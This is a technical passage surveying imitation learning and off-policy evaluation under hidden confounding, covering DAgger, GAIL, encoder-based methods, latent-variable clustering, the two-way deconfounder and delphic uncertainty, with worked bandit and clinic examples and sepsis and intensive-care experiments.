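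πₜ = βₜ · π_expert + (1 − βₜ) · π_learner

where βₜ is the expert's share.

DAgger was designed to fix distribution shift, which would disappear if the learner could copy the expert perfectly. Ortega and colleagues point out that a hidden variable makes the expert's labels necessary even for a perfect learner with unlimited data. To correct self-delusion, the learner also needs memory, because a policy that sees only the current state can't infer u from earlier events.

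DAgger keeps the original demonstrations in the dataset, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. This matters more here than in DAgger's original use, because the earlier actions in those demonstrations were the expert's. If we pool the two columns of the table, the expert's next choice is arm 3 in 1,050 of 5,500 unrewarded episodes, or 19%. With nine batches of learner episodes for each batch of demonstrations, the share falls to 15%. The bias fades as the learner's own episodes make up more of the dataset, but it fades more slowly if the dataset also includes episodes in which the expert shared the controls.

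Asking the expert is expensive, and the expert must also know the hidden variable in the *learner's* episodes, so a recording of the screen would not be enough. For example, a driver who labels a car's choices on an icy road needs that day's weather forecast for the road, and a doctor needs to have examined the patient the program is treating.

Language models also have more to learn because they must distinguish their own words from the user's. Ortega and colleagues point out that if each word had only two possible values, there would be 8 three-word histories without this distinction and 64 with it, and the model would have to learn the right prediction for each.

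### Inverse reinforcement learning

If the expert can't answer questions but the learner can act in the environment, inverse reinforcement learning is one option. It infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. In its adversarial form, a second model called a discriminator learns to score the expert's episodes higher than the learner's, and the learner uses reinforcement learning to raise its own score. Training alternates between the two until no scoring function separates the expert's episodes from the learner's.

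This can correct latching because training includes the learner's own mistakes. A learner that pulls a bad arm for an entire episode produces a long run of failures. Such runs are rare in the expert's episodes, so a discriminator that takes the history as input can penalise them. Ordinary cloning trains only on the expert's episodes, so it rarely encounters one.

Swamy and colleagues compare these approaches by bounding the average reward per step that the learner loses relative to the expert over a very long episode. For inverse reinforcement learning, this loss is at most the mismatch in reward that remains late in the episode. For DAgger, it is at most the remaining mismatch in actions times the reward lost in recovering from a single mistake. For cloning, their bound is the sum of the errors at every step, so early mistakes still count however long the episode lasts.

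The first two methods are guaranteed to match the expert only if a long enough history reveals what the learner needs to know about u and some policy in the learner's class can use that information. Swamy and colleagues prove that the bandit meets these conditions if the learner keeps trying every arm occasionally. The share of positive feedback from each arm then eventually reveals the best one.

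The adversarial form can be hard to train. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested a version of the best-known adversarial method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), on simulated robots in mazes. A hidden wind affected the robots, and the imitator could not see which way its robot was facing. GAIL reached 84.6% of the expert's performance in a medium maze that took about 300 steps, but only 13.1% in a large maze that took about 700. With a humanoid robot that needed more than 1,000 steps, it reached zero. Tagor and colleagues explain that the learner has to get through most of the maze before the discriminator can give it useful feedback about the later parts.

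They did much better with two methods that reuse stored experience, which averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks. One of them, SQIL, replaces the discriminator with a fixed reward of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step the learner took itself. All of these learners, including GAIL, also used a causal graph to choose which recorded variables to take as inputs, and methods that ignored the graph almost never reached the goal. The results show that inverse reinforcement learning can scale to long tasks, but they don't show that a learner with a memory could infer the wind or the robot's orientation without the graph.

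### Training an encoder on exploration data

Vuorio and colleagues avoid both expert queries and adversarial training. They split the problem in two, learning to infer the hidden variable from the learner's own exploration and learning how to act from the expert's demonstrations. Their system has three neural networks:

- an encoder q(û | history), which turns the history so far into a belief about a code û that stands in for the hidden variable;
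- a dynamics model p(s′ | s, a, û), which predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the code;
- a policy π(a | s, û), which chooses an action from the state and the code.

The learner first acts in the environment, where each episode has its own hidden u. The encoder and the dynamics model train together on these episodes to maximise, at each step,

E[log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, û)] − β · KL(q(û | history to t) ‖ q(û | history to t−1))

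The first term is larger when the code helps to predict the next state. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, so the second term penalises changes in the encoder's belief that the improved predictions don't justify. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Variational inference means maximising an objective like this instead of a likelihood that is too hard to compute.

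The encoder learns the interventional posterior because exploration ignores u. For an expert's episode and an exploration episode, the joint probabilities of u and the history are

expert: P(u) · Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, u) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u)

exploration: P(u) · Πₜ π_explore(aₜ | history) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u)

In the exploration line, the action factor is the same for every u, so it cancels from the posterior, as the learner's own choices did in counterfactual teaching. The learner may use its current guess û when exploring, since û comes only from the observed history, but it may not use the true u. Vuorio and colleagues explore with the policy they are training, which trains the encoder on the kind of situation that will arise later.

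In the second part, cloning, the encoder infers a code from each recorded expert episode, and the policy learns to predict the expert's actions from the state and that code. The expert's actions help train the policy but not the encoder.

The trained agent starts each new episode with a broad belief about û. It acts as the expert would under that belief, observes the next state, updates the belief with the encoder and acts again. In theory the agent should sample a value of û each time, as in Thompson sampling. Vuorio and colleagues used the mean of the belief instead and found that this made little difference.

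The method needs no expert during training, but a half-trained agent still has to explore under realistic conditions. The car would have to drive on real or well-simulated ice without the forecast.

### What the experiments found

In ten training runs on the five-armed bandit with 100-round episodes, the method closely matched the exact interventional policy, both on the expert's episodes and on its own. It took more training iterations than plain cloning and needed the extra exploration data.

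Vuorio and colleagues then used three simulated control tasks. They added noise to each so that the expert's actions were better evidence about the hidden variable than the environment's responses were.

| Task | Hidden from the imitator | Added noise | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Whether the controls for the left and right engines are swapped | A random action replaces the chosen one 15% of the time | 500 |
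| HalfCheetah | The target speed | The "too fast or too slow" signal is random 20% of the time | 1,000 |
| Ant | The location of the goal | Random error in the goal's reported distance and direction | 200 |

The experiments compared five imitators, each trained five or six times: plain behavioural cloning with a memory, an "oracle" clone that was given the hidden variable, DAgger, GAIL and the proposed method. Training used fresh demonstrations throughout, so a shortage of data could not have caused any failure. The paper reports the returns as learning curves.

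In all three tasks, plain cloning did much worse than the oracle, while DAgger quickly approached the oracle's performance. The new method clearly beat plain cloning in every task, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. In Ant, a single noisy signal can't reveal the direction of the goal, so an agent may set off the wrong way. DAgger has an advantage there because the expert shows the learner how to recover from a bad start, whereas the new method has to learn this from demonstrations that contain few such mistakes.

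GAIL beat plain cloning only in LunarLander, where it still did worse than the new method. In HalfCheetah and Ant it did worse than plain cloning, although it collected four times as many episodes per update as the other methods. It also failed to match the expert on the bandit. Vuorio and colleagues explain that a deterministic policy can always maximise the kind of reward GAIL learns, whereas the bandit expert chooses partly at random.

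An agent can fail to copy that randomness without losing any reward. One that always pulled the best arm would earn 0.75 per round, compared with 0.55 for the expert. The bandit result therefore shows that GAIL did not learn the interventional policy, and learning that policy is a different goal from matching the expert's reward.

For the control tasks, Vuorio and colleagues changed their method in two ways. They trained the dynamics model to predict several steps ahead, and they trained the policy on a code inferred from the expert episode up to the current step, rather than from the whole episode. They found that the code from the partial episode worked better, and it resembles what the agent has when deployed.

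In principle, training the policy on the current code can reintroduce the bias. After an unrewarded pull of arm 3, the encoder may correctly give arm 3 a probability of only 0.08 of being the best. But in the expert's episodes, the next pull is arm 3 again 27% of the time, so a policy trained to predict that pull from the current belief would learn to choose arm 3 again at that 27% rate. A code inferred from a long, complete episode avoids this because it usually identifies the true value. Any such bias must have been small in the two tasks where the method matched DAgger.

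Vuorio and colleagues also ran HalfCheetah without noise in the speed signal, as Swamy and colleagues had done, but found that plain cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the gap between cloning and DAgger in the earlier experiment may have come from distribution shift, since Swamy and colleagues gave their clones only 25 demonstrations. If so, the earlier result is weak evidence about self-delusion, and the noisy version is the better test.

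### Learning from demonstrations alone

Ortega and colleagues called this case an open problem in 2021 because counterfactual teaching fails when the learner has only recorded episodes. Suppose the learner trains on a record of the two-box game. In one round, the prize was in box 2 and the expert opened it, but the learner picks box 1. The record doesn't include what was in box 1, so the episode can't continue.

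The trainer might switch to another recorded round in which the expert did open box 1, but the prize was in box 1 in every such round. The substitute round would therefore reward the learner whichever box it picked, and the learner would learn that its own choice determines where the prize is. More rounds would not help, since they all follow the same pattern.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that the interventional policy can nevertheless be learned from demonstrations if each recorded episode is long and varied enough. Their Theorem 1 treats each recorded episode i as a stand-in for its unknown value of u. Because u stays fixed, counting within the episode gives two estimates:

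- P̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a), how the environment responded in that episode;
- π̂ᵢ(a | s), how the expert acted in that episode.

A new agent then compares its own experience with each recorded episode. It gives episode i the weight

wᵢ ∝ Πₜ P̂ᵢ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

and acts according to the weighted average

π(a | history) = Σᵢ wᵢ · π̂ᵢ(a | s)

The weights depend only on how well episode i predicts the *responses* to the agent's actions, so the agent's choice of actions is never evidence by itself. In the bandit, suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The one in five recorded episodes in which arm 3 gave good rewards get a weight of 0.25, and the others get 0.75. The agent's belief that arm 3 is best is therefore 0.08, the interventional value.

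With infinitely many recorded episodes, the values of u appear in their true proportions. The two estimates are exact if the episodes are infinitely long and the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often within each one. The weighted average over episodes then equals the interventional policy, which completes the proof.

These conditions are demanding. The hidden variable must stay the same for the whole episode, or the counts would mix several values of it. Every state-action pair must also occur infinitely often in *each* episode, a property called recurrence. Pooling episodes can't make up for a missing pair, since the log doesn't show which episodes have the same u.

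The expert with the two boxes never opens the wrong one, so recurrence fails and the log cannot distinguish between two worlds. In the first, the prize has a fixed location that the expert knows. In the second, the expert chooses by mood and someone always puts the prize in the chosen box. An agent that opens box 1 should expect a prize with probability 1/2 in the first world and with certainty in the second.

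Even when recurrence holds, the counts are less reliable if the expert is decisive. In 100 rounds, the bandit expert who picks the best arm 60% of the time pulls each other arm about ten times, which is enough to estimate roughly how often that arm gives a reward. An expert who picked the best arm 96% of the time would pull each other arm about once. Decisive experts' actions also produce the worst self-delusion, so the theorem is hardest to apply where it would help the most. A medical record with only a handful of visits per patient is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions.

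Averaging over an entire dataset at every step would be slow, so Vuorio and colleagues also outline a version with neural networks. One encoder takes complete expert episodes as input and learns a code that explains both the expert's actions and the environment's responses. This encoder treats actions as evidence about the hidden variable, which is correct for the expert's episodes. The system then uses the learned dynamics model to generate artificial episodes in which actions don't depend on the code, and trains a second encoder on them for deployment.

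The artificial episodes replace real exploration, so they can be no more accurate than the dynamics model that generates them. Where the expert never tried an action, the model's prediction of the response is a guess. The published experiments all use the version with real exploration.

### Does the learner have to interact with the environment?

Swamy and colleagues state that interaction with the environment is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and latching. Theorem 1 seems to contradict the claim that interaction is necessary, since its learner never interacts with anything during training.

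Their argument that interaction is necessary rests on an example. A learner walks along a cliff, and at step t it takes the fatal action with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate falls towards zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after T steps is only 1/(T + 1), and it earns nothing after a fall. A learner can therefore become almost perfect at predicting the expert and still lose nearly all of the reward. (The published proof adds up the chances of falling without allowing for earlier falls, so it arrives at an infinite average loss. The correct figure is the whole of the reward, which still supports the point.)

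Nothing is hidden in the cliff example, so it illustrates compounding errors but doesn't show whether a learner can infer a hidden variable from a log. It also shows only that a cloned policy fails on *some* problems. Theorem 1 excludes cliffs because a learner that falls off can't climb back up to revisit the states at the top. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so no small errors remain to accumulate.

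The two results are therefore compatible, but the claim that interaction is necessary is too strong. When Theorem 1's conditions hold, a method that removes the expert's action probabilities from the belief can avoid latching without interaction. Swamy and colleagues were analysing methods that simply match the expert's choices on the expert's own histories. Theorem 1 does not weaken their case for interaction when episodes are short, the expert is decisive or mistakes can't be undone.

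### Hidden variables that change during an episode

Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that a code fixed for the whole episode is a poor fit for hidden variables that change within it, such as ice that covers only a few hundred metres of road. Expert queries don't have this limitation, because the learner's action factors cancel whether or not u changes. But if u is redrawn at every step and affects only that step, the history can't help the learner refine its estimate, as Swamy and colleagues note.

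Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, drop both the fixed variable and the interaction. Their example is an airline that sets ticket prices. The staff know about seasonal demand, which the log omits and which changes over time. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the prices, but the staff don't know them when they choose a profit margin. The recorded action is

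aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + noiseₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, uₜ is the demand and the noise comes from the costs. The noise can also affect the states, so a clone may mistake its effects for the expert's intentions. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is simply added to the action and that noise from k or more steps earlier is independent of the present noise. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as an instrument to separate the expert's intended action from the noise.

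They trained imitators on 40 episodes of 500 steps, in the ticket problem and in three simulated robot tasks with a changing target speed. Their method came closest to the expert in all four. Plain cloning failed in the ticket problem even with access to the history, which suggests that history is of little use there until the noise is dealt with. The method's advantage shrank as k rose from 1 to 20, and at 20 steps in the ticket problem it did about as well as a method that does not try to infer demand.

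However, this method does not remove self-delusion. Its target is the expert's average action given the whole history:

π(history) = E[π_E(sₜ, uₜ) | history]

The history includes past actions and the average is over the expert's episodes, so without noise the formula is the conditional policy. It would latch in the same way in the five-armed bandit. Shao and colleagues write that solving their general problem also solves the earlier ones, including Vuorio and colleagues' problem with a fixed hidden variable, but this is true only when the history reveals u well.

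Their error bound reflects this in the term 2δT², where T is the number of steps and δ measures how poorly the history reveals u in the expert's episodes. When the first few steps reveal little about u, as in the bandit, this term is too large for the bound to rule out latching. The method may still do well if the environment's responses are informative or if u changes often enough for old mistakes to lose their influence. In the ticket problem, demand changed about every 30 steps.

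The assumption about noise also limits the method. Shao and colleagues say it does not suit every setting and single out healthcare, where confounders usually do more than add a random amount to the action.

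## Latent-variable models for estimating what a new policy would earn

A learner can estimate what an untried policy would earn if the log includes rewards and the learner can correct for the confounding. One approach is to use a latent-variable model, which includes the unobserved confounder as a hidden, or "latent", variable and infers it from the recorded data.

For a confounder u that stays fixed throughout an episode, the recipe has four steps:

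1. Choose a form for u, such as two groups of patients or a short list of numbers.
2. Fit a joint model of actions, rewards and transitions to whole episodes. With b for the behaviour policy, the model gives each recorded episode the probability Σᵤ P(u) · Πₜ b(aₜ | sₜ, u) · P(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u).
3. Replace b with the new policy π and work out the value V(π, u) for each u.
4. Average these values: V(π) = Σᵤ P(u) · V(π, u).

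The factor b(aₜ | sₜ, u) causes the conditional policy's errors in imitation. It belongs in step 2 because the doctors' choices are evidence about their patients, but it drops out in step 3 because the new policy doesn't take u as an input.

Step 4 uses the hidden variable's marginal distribution, P(u), as weights because using its distribution given the logged action would reproduce the clinic's misleading 0.65.

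Averaging over u also has to come last. Suppose half of all patients respond to a drug every month and the other half never do. The probability that a randomly chosen patient responds three months in a row is then 1/2, but a model that averaged over u separately each month would estimate it as 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that estimates the value of each state and action by working backwards from the last step, can make this kind of mistake. Kausik and colleagues give an example in which the true value grows in proportion to the number of steps H, but the estimate grows no faster than log H, so the error grows with the length of the episode.

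### What repeated decisions reveal

Step 2 is the hard part of the recipe. A two-group model of the clinic has seven unknowns: the share of patients in good health, two treatment rates and four recovery rates. A log of single visits provides only three independent numbers, the share of patients treated and the recovery rates with and without treatment. Many settings of the seven unknowns reproduce those three numbers exactly.

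Repeated visits add information because a patient's health affects all of them. If doctors decide independently at each visit, with the same odds as before, the treatment decisions alone involve three unknowns: the share of patients in good health and the treatment rate in each of the two health groups.

| Recorded quantity | Value in the clinic |
|---|---|
| Treated on a given visit | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.500 |
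| Treated on two given visits | 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.410 |
| Treated on three given visits | 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365 |

The first two numbers fit more than one explanation. For example, 61% of patients might get the treatment 82% of the time while the remaining 39% never get it. That would also give 0.500 and 0.410, but it predicts 0.336 for three visits. All three numbers together give three equations in three unknowns, and the only solution is the true one, except that the two group labels can be swapped.

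Once the model has sorted patients into groups, it can compare treated and untreated patients within each group. With five visits per patient, sorting patients by whether the doctors treated them at most visits would put fewer than 1% in the wrong group. With one visit, the same rule puts every treated patient in one group and every untreated patient in the other, so neither group has both kinds of patient to compare.

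This only works if the doctors are somewhat inconsistent, so that the log contains both treated and untreated patients in each group.

The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions. Doctors who tend to repeat their last prescription out of habit would also produce correlated decisions. A model that leaves out habit would attribute the correlation to hidden groups of patients and then compare recovery rates between groups that don't exist.

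### Sorting whole episodes

Kausik and colleagues turn this idea into an evaluation method for confounders that stay fixed throughout each episode. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and an algorithm sorts the episodes into them. A standard evaluation method then estimates the new policy's value within each cluster. The final estimate is the average of these values, weighted by each cluster's share of the episodes.

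They prove that the estimate converges on the true value under three main conditions:

- For any two groups, there must be some state and action that both groups reach often and that lead to noticeably different next states.
- Each episode must be much longer than its mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop mattering.
- The log must cover the states and actions that the new policy would reach.

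The required length also grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of episodes, because the proof requires every episode to be assigned to the right cluster, and more episodes mean more chances of an error. Evaluation does not always need such accuracy. In the three-visit clinic, a simple majority rule would misplace nearly 3% of patients, yet the three shares in the table still identify both groups' treatment rates.

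But for some logs of short episodes, no method can accurately estimate what a new policy would earn. In their preprint, Kausik and colleagues construct two worlds whose confounders stay fixed within each episode. Episodes no longer than about the mixing time have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, yet a new policy's value differs between them by an amount proportional to H.

They tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hidden variable was whether the patient had diabetes. They changed the simulator so that diabetes did not affect the rewards or the starting state, and they left glucose levels out of the clustering step because those would have revealed which patients had diabetes.

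The experiments compared the clustering method with a model that ignored the groups and with expectation-maximisation (EM), a common fitting method that alternates between guessing each episode's group and updating the model. EM started from random guesses. Over ten trials, the clustering method generally gave lower errors than either alternative. When gradient ascent was then used to improve a policy, only the version that used the clusters did well. EM's failure shows that a common fitting method can miss a hidden variable even when it is recoverable in principle.

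Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one, even when the groups are known exactly. The deployed agent doesn't know which group a patient belongs to, so it needs a single policy that works well on average. Kausik and colleagues note that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their gradient method is guaranteed only to reach a policy that small changes can't improve.

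Their results for the three kinds of confounder are as follows:

| Hidden confounder | Can unlimited data give the new policy's value? |
|---|---|
| Fixed for the episode | Yes, if episodes are long enough and the groups differ enough |
| Redrawn at every step | Not in general, even with a limit on how strongly it influenced the actions |
| Changes with the history | Not in general, and fitted Q-evaluation can fail badly even if the behaviour policy ignored it |

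### Confounders redrawn at every step

Later decisions carry no information about a confounder that is redrawn at each step, except through its effect on the next state. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2020) nevertheless give a way to evaluate policies in this case, in *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*. Their example is an app that tells people with type 1 diabetes when to inject insulin. The log contains glucose levels and injections, but not meals or exercise, which affect both. Bennett and colleagues treat meals and exercise as independent from step to step, and aim to estimate the new policy's long-run average reward.

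The method uses the state, the action and the next state as proxies for the hidden variable. For example, if glucose rises after an injection, the person has probably just eaten. The method has three stages.

The first is a model φ(u | s, a, s′), which gives the probability of each hidden value once the state, action and next state are known.

The second is a ratio d(s), which measures how much more often the new policy would visit state s than the behaviour policy did. In the long run, the visits to a state must equal the flow into it from other states. This gives the condition

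d(s′) = E[d(S) · β(S, A, S′) | S′ = s′]

where β is the average of π(A | S) / b(A | S, U) over the values of U that φ considers likely. The average of d over the log must also equal 1. Bennett and colleagues prove that only one function d satisfies both conditions.

The third stage estimates the policy's value as a weighted average of the logged rewards. The method sets the weights to keep the error small for every reward function in a broad class, so the analyst doesn't need to model the rewards. It also penalizes large weights because they make the estimate noisy.

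If φ and d are accurate enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps. Bennett and colleagues also consider a hidden variable that carries over a little from one step to the next, as a large meal might. The resulting bias is small if the rest of the episode adds little information about u beyond what the step itself provides, and if the new policy doesn't greatly change the joint distribution of u and the state.

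These guarantees are consistent with Kausik and colleagues' proof that a log may not determine the value under per-step confounding, because Bennett and colleagues take φ as given. Kausik and colleagues construct two worlds that can't be told apart from the log, and the correct φ differs between them. The analyst therefore needs some other source of knowledge to obtain φ in the method's first stage.

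One such source would be a smaller study in which patients using the same app also kept a food diary. Those patients would have to time their injections the same way as the patients in the main log, because φ depends on how the behaviour policy responds to meals.

### One factor per patient and one per time step

Many real confounders change over time, but not independently. *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) assumes two types of hidden variable. Some belong to an individual and stay constant, such as education or income. Others change over time but are the same for everyone at a given moment, such as the weather or a public holiday.

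The two-way assumption helps by reducing the number of unknowns. With N episodes of T steps, a separate hidden value at every step would mean N × T unknowns, as many as there are recorded steps. The two-way assumption needs only N + T. For 1,000 patients followed for 50 steps, that is 1,050 unknowns instead of 50,000.

For linear models, Yu and colleagues prove that the two-way model's predictions converge on the truth as N and T both grow. Using a separate value for every step leaves an error that doesn't shrink, because the model fits the noise. Using only one value per patient also leaves a lasting error if some hidden factors change over time.

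Their general method uses neural networks. Each patient i gets a list of numbers uᵢ and each time step t gets a list wₜ. One network predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action, uᵢ and wₜ, while another predicts the logged action from the state, uᵢ and wₜ. Training adjusts the networks and both sets of numbers together to minimise

(1 − α) × (error in predicting states and rewards) + α × (error in predicting actions)

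where α lies between 0 and 1. To evaluate a new policy, the computer simulates each patient again with that patient's estimated uᵢ and the estimated sequence of wₜ, but chooses the actions by the new policy. It then averages the rewards. The patients in the log already occur in their natural proportions, so this average uses the hidden variable's own distribution, as the recipe requires.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in their estimate, but one of its terms is the average error in the estimated hidden factors multiplied by the length of the episode. They assume that the error in the factors is small, citing their result for simple linear models as support. For the neural-network version, the proof therefore leaves open whether the hidden factors can be estimated from the log accurately enough to give a good estimate.

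In simulations that followed the two-way assumption, the method usually had the lowest error of nine methods on an artificial control problem, and always had the lowest on a model of tumour growth. Removing either the patient factors or the time factors made it much worse. Learning to predict the doctors' actions as well as the outcomes reduced the error on the control problem but increased it on the tumour model.

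They also added hidden factors specific to both a patient and a moment, which the method can't represent. Such factors are common in medicine. For example, a patient may feel worse than usual on a particular day. In the control problem, the method performed well unless the two-way structure disappeared completely. In the tumour model, it stopped outperforming the other methods at the mildest violation tested.

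Yu and colleagues then applied the two-way model to 3,707 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They report that it predicted held-out states and rewards better than the alternatives, but its average error was 0.251, compared with 0.252 for an ordinary model without hidden variables, and this difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.005. Both models also ranked a policy tailored to each patient above three cruder ones, as they had expected. Neither test gives a reason to prefer the two-way model to one that ignores confounding.

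A larger test set would not settle the matter, because the doctors who treated the held-out patients also knew more than the log records.

### When the prior decides the answer

In the first clinic, where each patient has one visit, a Bayesian analyst cannot identify the confounder. Suppose the analyst considers two models, one for each of the clinics whose logs have the same distribution. The treatment's effect on the recovery rate is −0.10 in the true model and +0.30 in the model without confounding.

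Let q be the prior probability of the true model. By Bayes' rule, the data change the odds between the models by the ratio of the probabilities that the models give to the log:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(log | true model) / P(log | model without confounding)

Both models give every possible log the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. This is true after ten patients and after ten million. The analyst's average estimate of the effect is

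(1 − q) × 0.30 + q × (−0.10) = 0.30 − 0.40q

| Prior weight on the true model, q | Average effect | Choice that looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.26 | Treat everyone |
| 0.50 | +0.10 | Treat everyone |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | Neither |
| 0.90 | −0.06 | Treat no one |

The expected effect of treating everyone is negative only when q, the probability of the harmful world, exceeds 0.75, because the benefit in one world is three times the harm in the other. An analyst who thinks the harmful world is twice as likely as the other (q = 0.67) would therefore still treat everyone.

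In practice, a model's rates are unknown, and the analyst must put priors on them. These priors may make the observed rates of treatment and recovery more probable under one model than under the other, which shifts the odds between the models. As the log grows, this shift settles at a fixed size that depends on the priors. If the hidden variable were identifiable, the evidence against a wrong model would keep growing.

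If the analyst keeps both models, the standard deviation of the effect stays at 0.40 × √(q(1 − q)), or 0.20 when q is 0.5, regardless of the number of patients. Leaving u out of the model amounts to setting q to zero, which leaves this uncertainty out of the estimate.

### Delphic uncertainty

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) propose measuring this remaining uncertainty and making a learner avoid it. They call the disagreement among compatible worlds, such as the two models of the clinic, delphic uncertainty, where "delphic" means ambiguous.

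Let Q be the estimated value of an action, w a compatible world and θ the parameters fitted within that world. The variance of Q then splits into three parts:

Var(Q) = E[Var(Q | θ, w)] + E[Var(E[Q | θ, w] | w)] + Var(E[Q | w])

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, the ordinary randomness of outcomes. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from estimating the parameters with limited data. The third is delphic uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data.

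In the clinic, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.65 in one world and 0.45 in the other. If both worlds are equally likely, the three parts for a single treated patient are roughly these:

| Part of the variance | Log of 1,000 patients | Log of 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric: whether this patient recovers | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Epistemic: error in the estimated rates | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
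| Delphic: which world is the real one | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To estimate the delphic part, Pace and colleagues train several models on the same log. Each model has an encoder ν(z | episode), which turns a recorded episode into a distribution over a hidden code z, together with a behaviour policy b(a | s, z) and a value function Q(s, a, z). Training maximises

E[log Q(s, a, z) + α · log b(a | s, z)] − β · KL(ν(z | episode) ‖ p(z))

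Here log Q measures how well the model predicts the rewards that followed, and p(z) is a prior distribution for the code. As in the imitation encoder, the last term penalises a code that depends heavily on the episode.

The models differ in the dimension of the code (1 to 16) and the variance of the prior (0.01, 0.1 or 1). Each model estimates the value of the new policy's action, reweighting by π(a | s) / b(a | s, z) to correct for the behaviour policy's choices. (The printed formula averages over all episodes. For the clinic, it gives the right answer of 0.45 for treating everyone only if untreated patients count as zero.) The variance of these estimates across models is the delphic uncertainty D(s, a).

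The learner itself is conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method. Like other forms of Q-learning, it learns the value of each action by moving its estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It also pushes down the estimates for actions that the log does not support. Pace and colleagues subtract a further penalty from the target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · D(s, a)

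where the maximum is over the next action a′ and λ sets how cautious the learner is.

The penalty changes the learner's choice only if the difference in outcome between the worlds is larger for some actions than for others. In the clinic, the difference is the same for both actions. Treating no one gives 0.35 in one world and 0.55 in the other, so D is 0.01 for each action when q is 0.5. A learner that starts from the log's figures of 0.65 and 0.35 would subtract the same amount from both and keep treating everyone, whatever λ is.

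It would also overlook a safer option, which is to treat a random half of the patients. That policy gives a recovery rate of 0.50 in both worlds, so it has no delphic uncertainty. The penalty applies to each action separately, so it doesn't account for risks that cancel out when actions are mixed.

### Results for sepsis and intensive care

The first experiment used a version of the same sepsis simulator, again with diabetes as the hidden variable, which affected 20% of patients. The behaviour policy was optimal given each patient's diabetes status, except that it took a random action 10% of the time in the original dataset. Of the three treatments, only vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) had effects that depended on diabetes.

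As expected, the estimated delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the confounded treatment, even though the ensemble was not given this information. It also increased as the behaviour policy depended more strongly on diabetes, and it did not fall with more data.

Pace and colleagues measure the strength of confounding by how many times more likely an action can be under one hidden value than under another. With a ratio of 46, the average returns over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

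| Method | Return, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by direct interaction | 67.8 ± 1.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning with the delphic penalty | 54.9 ± 4.6 |
| Behavioural cloning | 38.5 ± 4.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 ± 3.5 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, another offline method | 18.5 ± 2.4 |

The penalty recovered about two-thirds of the gap between conservative Q-learning and learning by interaction. When the learner instead excluded every action above an uncertainty threshold, its return fell to 24.6, below that of the unmodified method. Giving less weight to uncertain records produced a return of 44.7.

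But the confounder in this simulator, diabetes, may be identifiable. It lasts for the whole episode, and Kausik and colleagues recovered the groups from a modified version with longer episodes. Some of the disagreement among the models may have arisen because they were hard to fit, rather than because different environments would produce the same distribution of logged data.

The second experiment used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays at a hospital in Bern. The learner chose each hour whether to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither, with rewards for avoiding circulatory failure. Pace and colleagues hid up to 14 recorded variables, such as age, weight and diagnosis, from the learner, then restored them to estimate what each policy would earn.

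| Hidden variables | Strength of confounding | Behavioural cloning | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 ± 0.8 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 ± 0.9 | 59.6 ± 1.7 | 65.7 ± 1.2 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 0.7 | 66.8 ± 1.1 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |

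The gain was two to six points in the strongly confounded cases and disappeared in the weakly confounded ones. Confounding explains only part of the drop from the bottom row to the top, because a policy without access to age or diagnosis would do worse even if the learner estimated every effect exactly.

The evaluation corrects only for the variables the experimenters hid. The real doctors also knew things the hospital never recorded, and these could bias all the figures. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for such factors, although they developed the method because of them.

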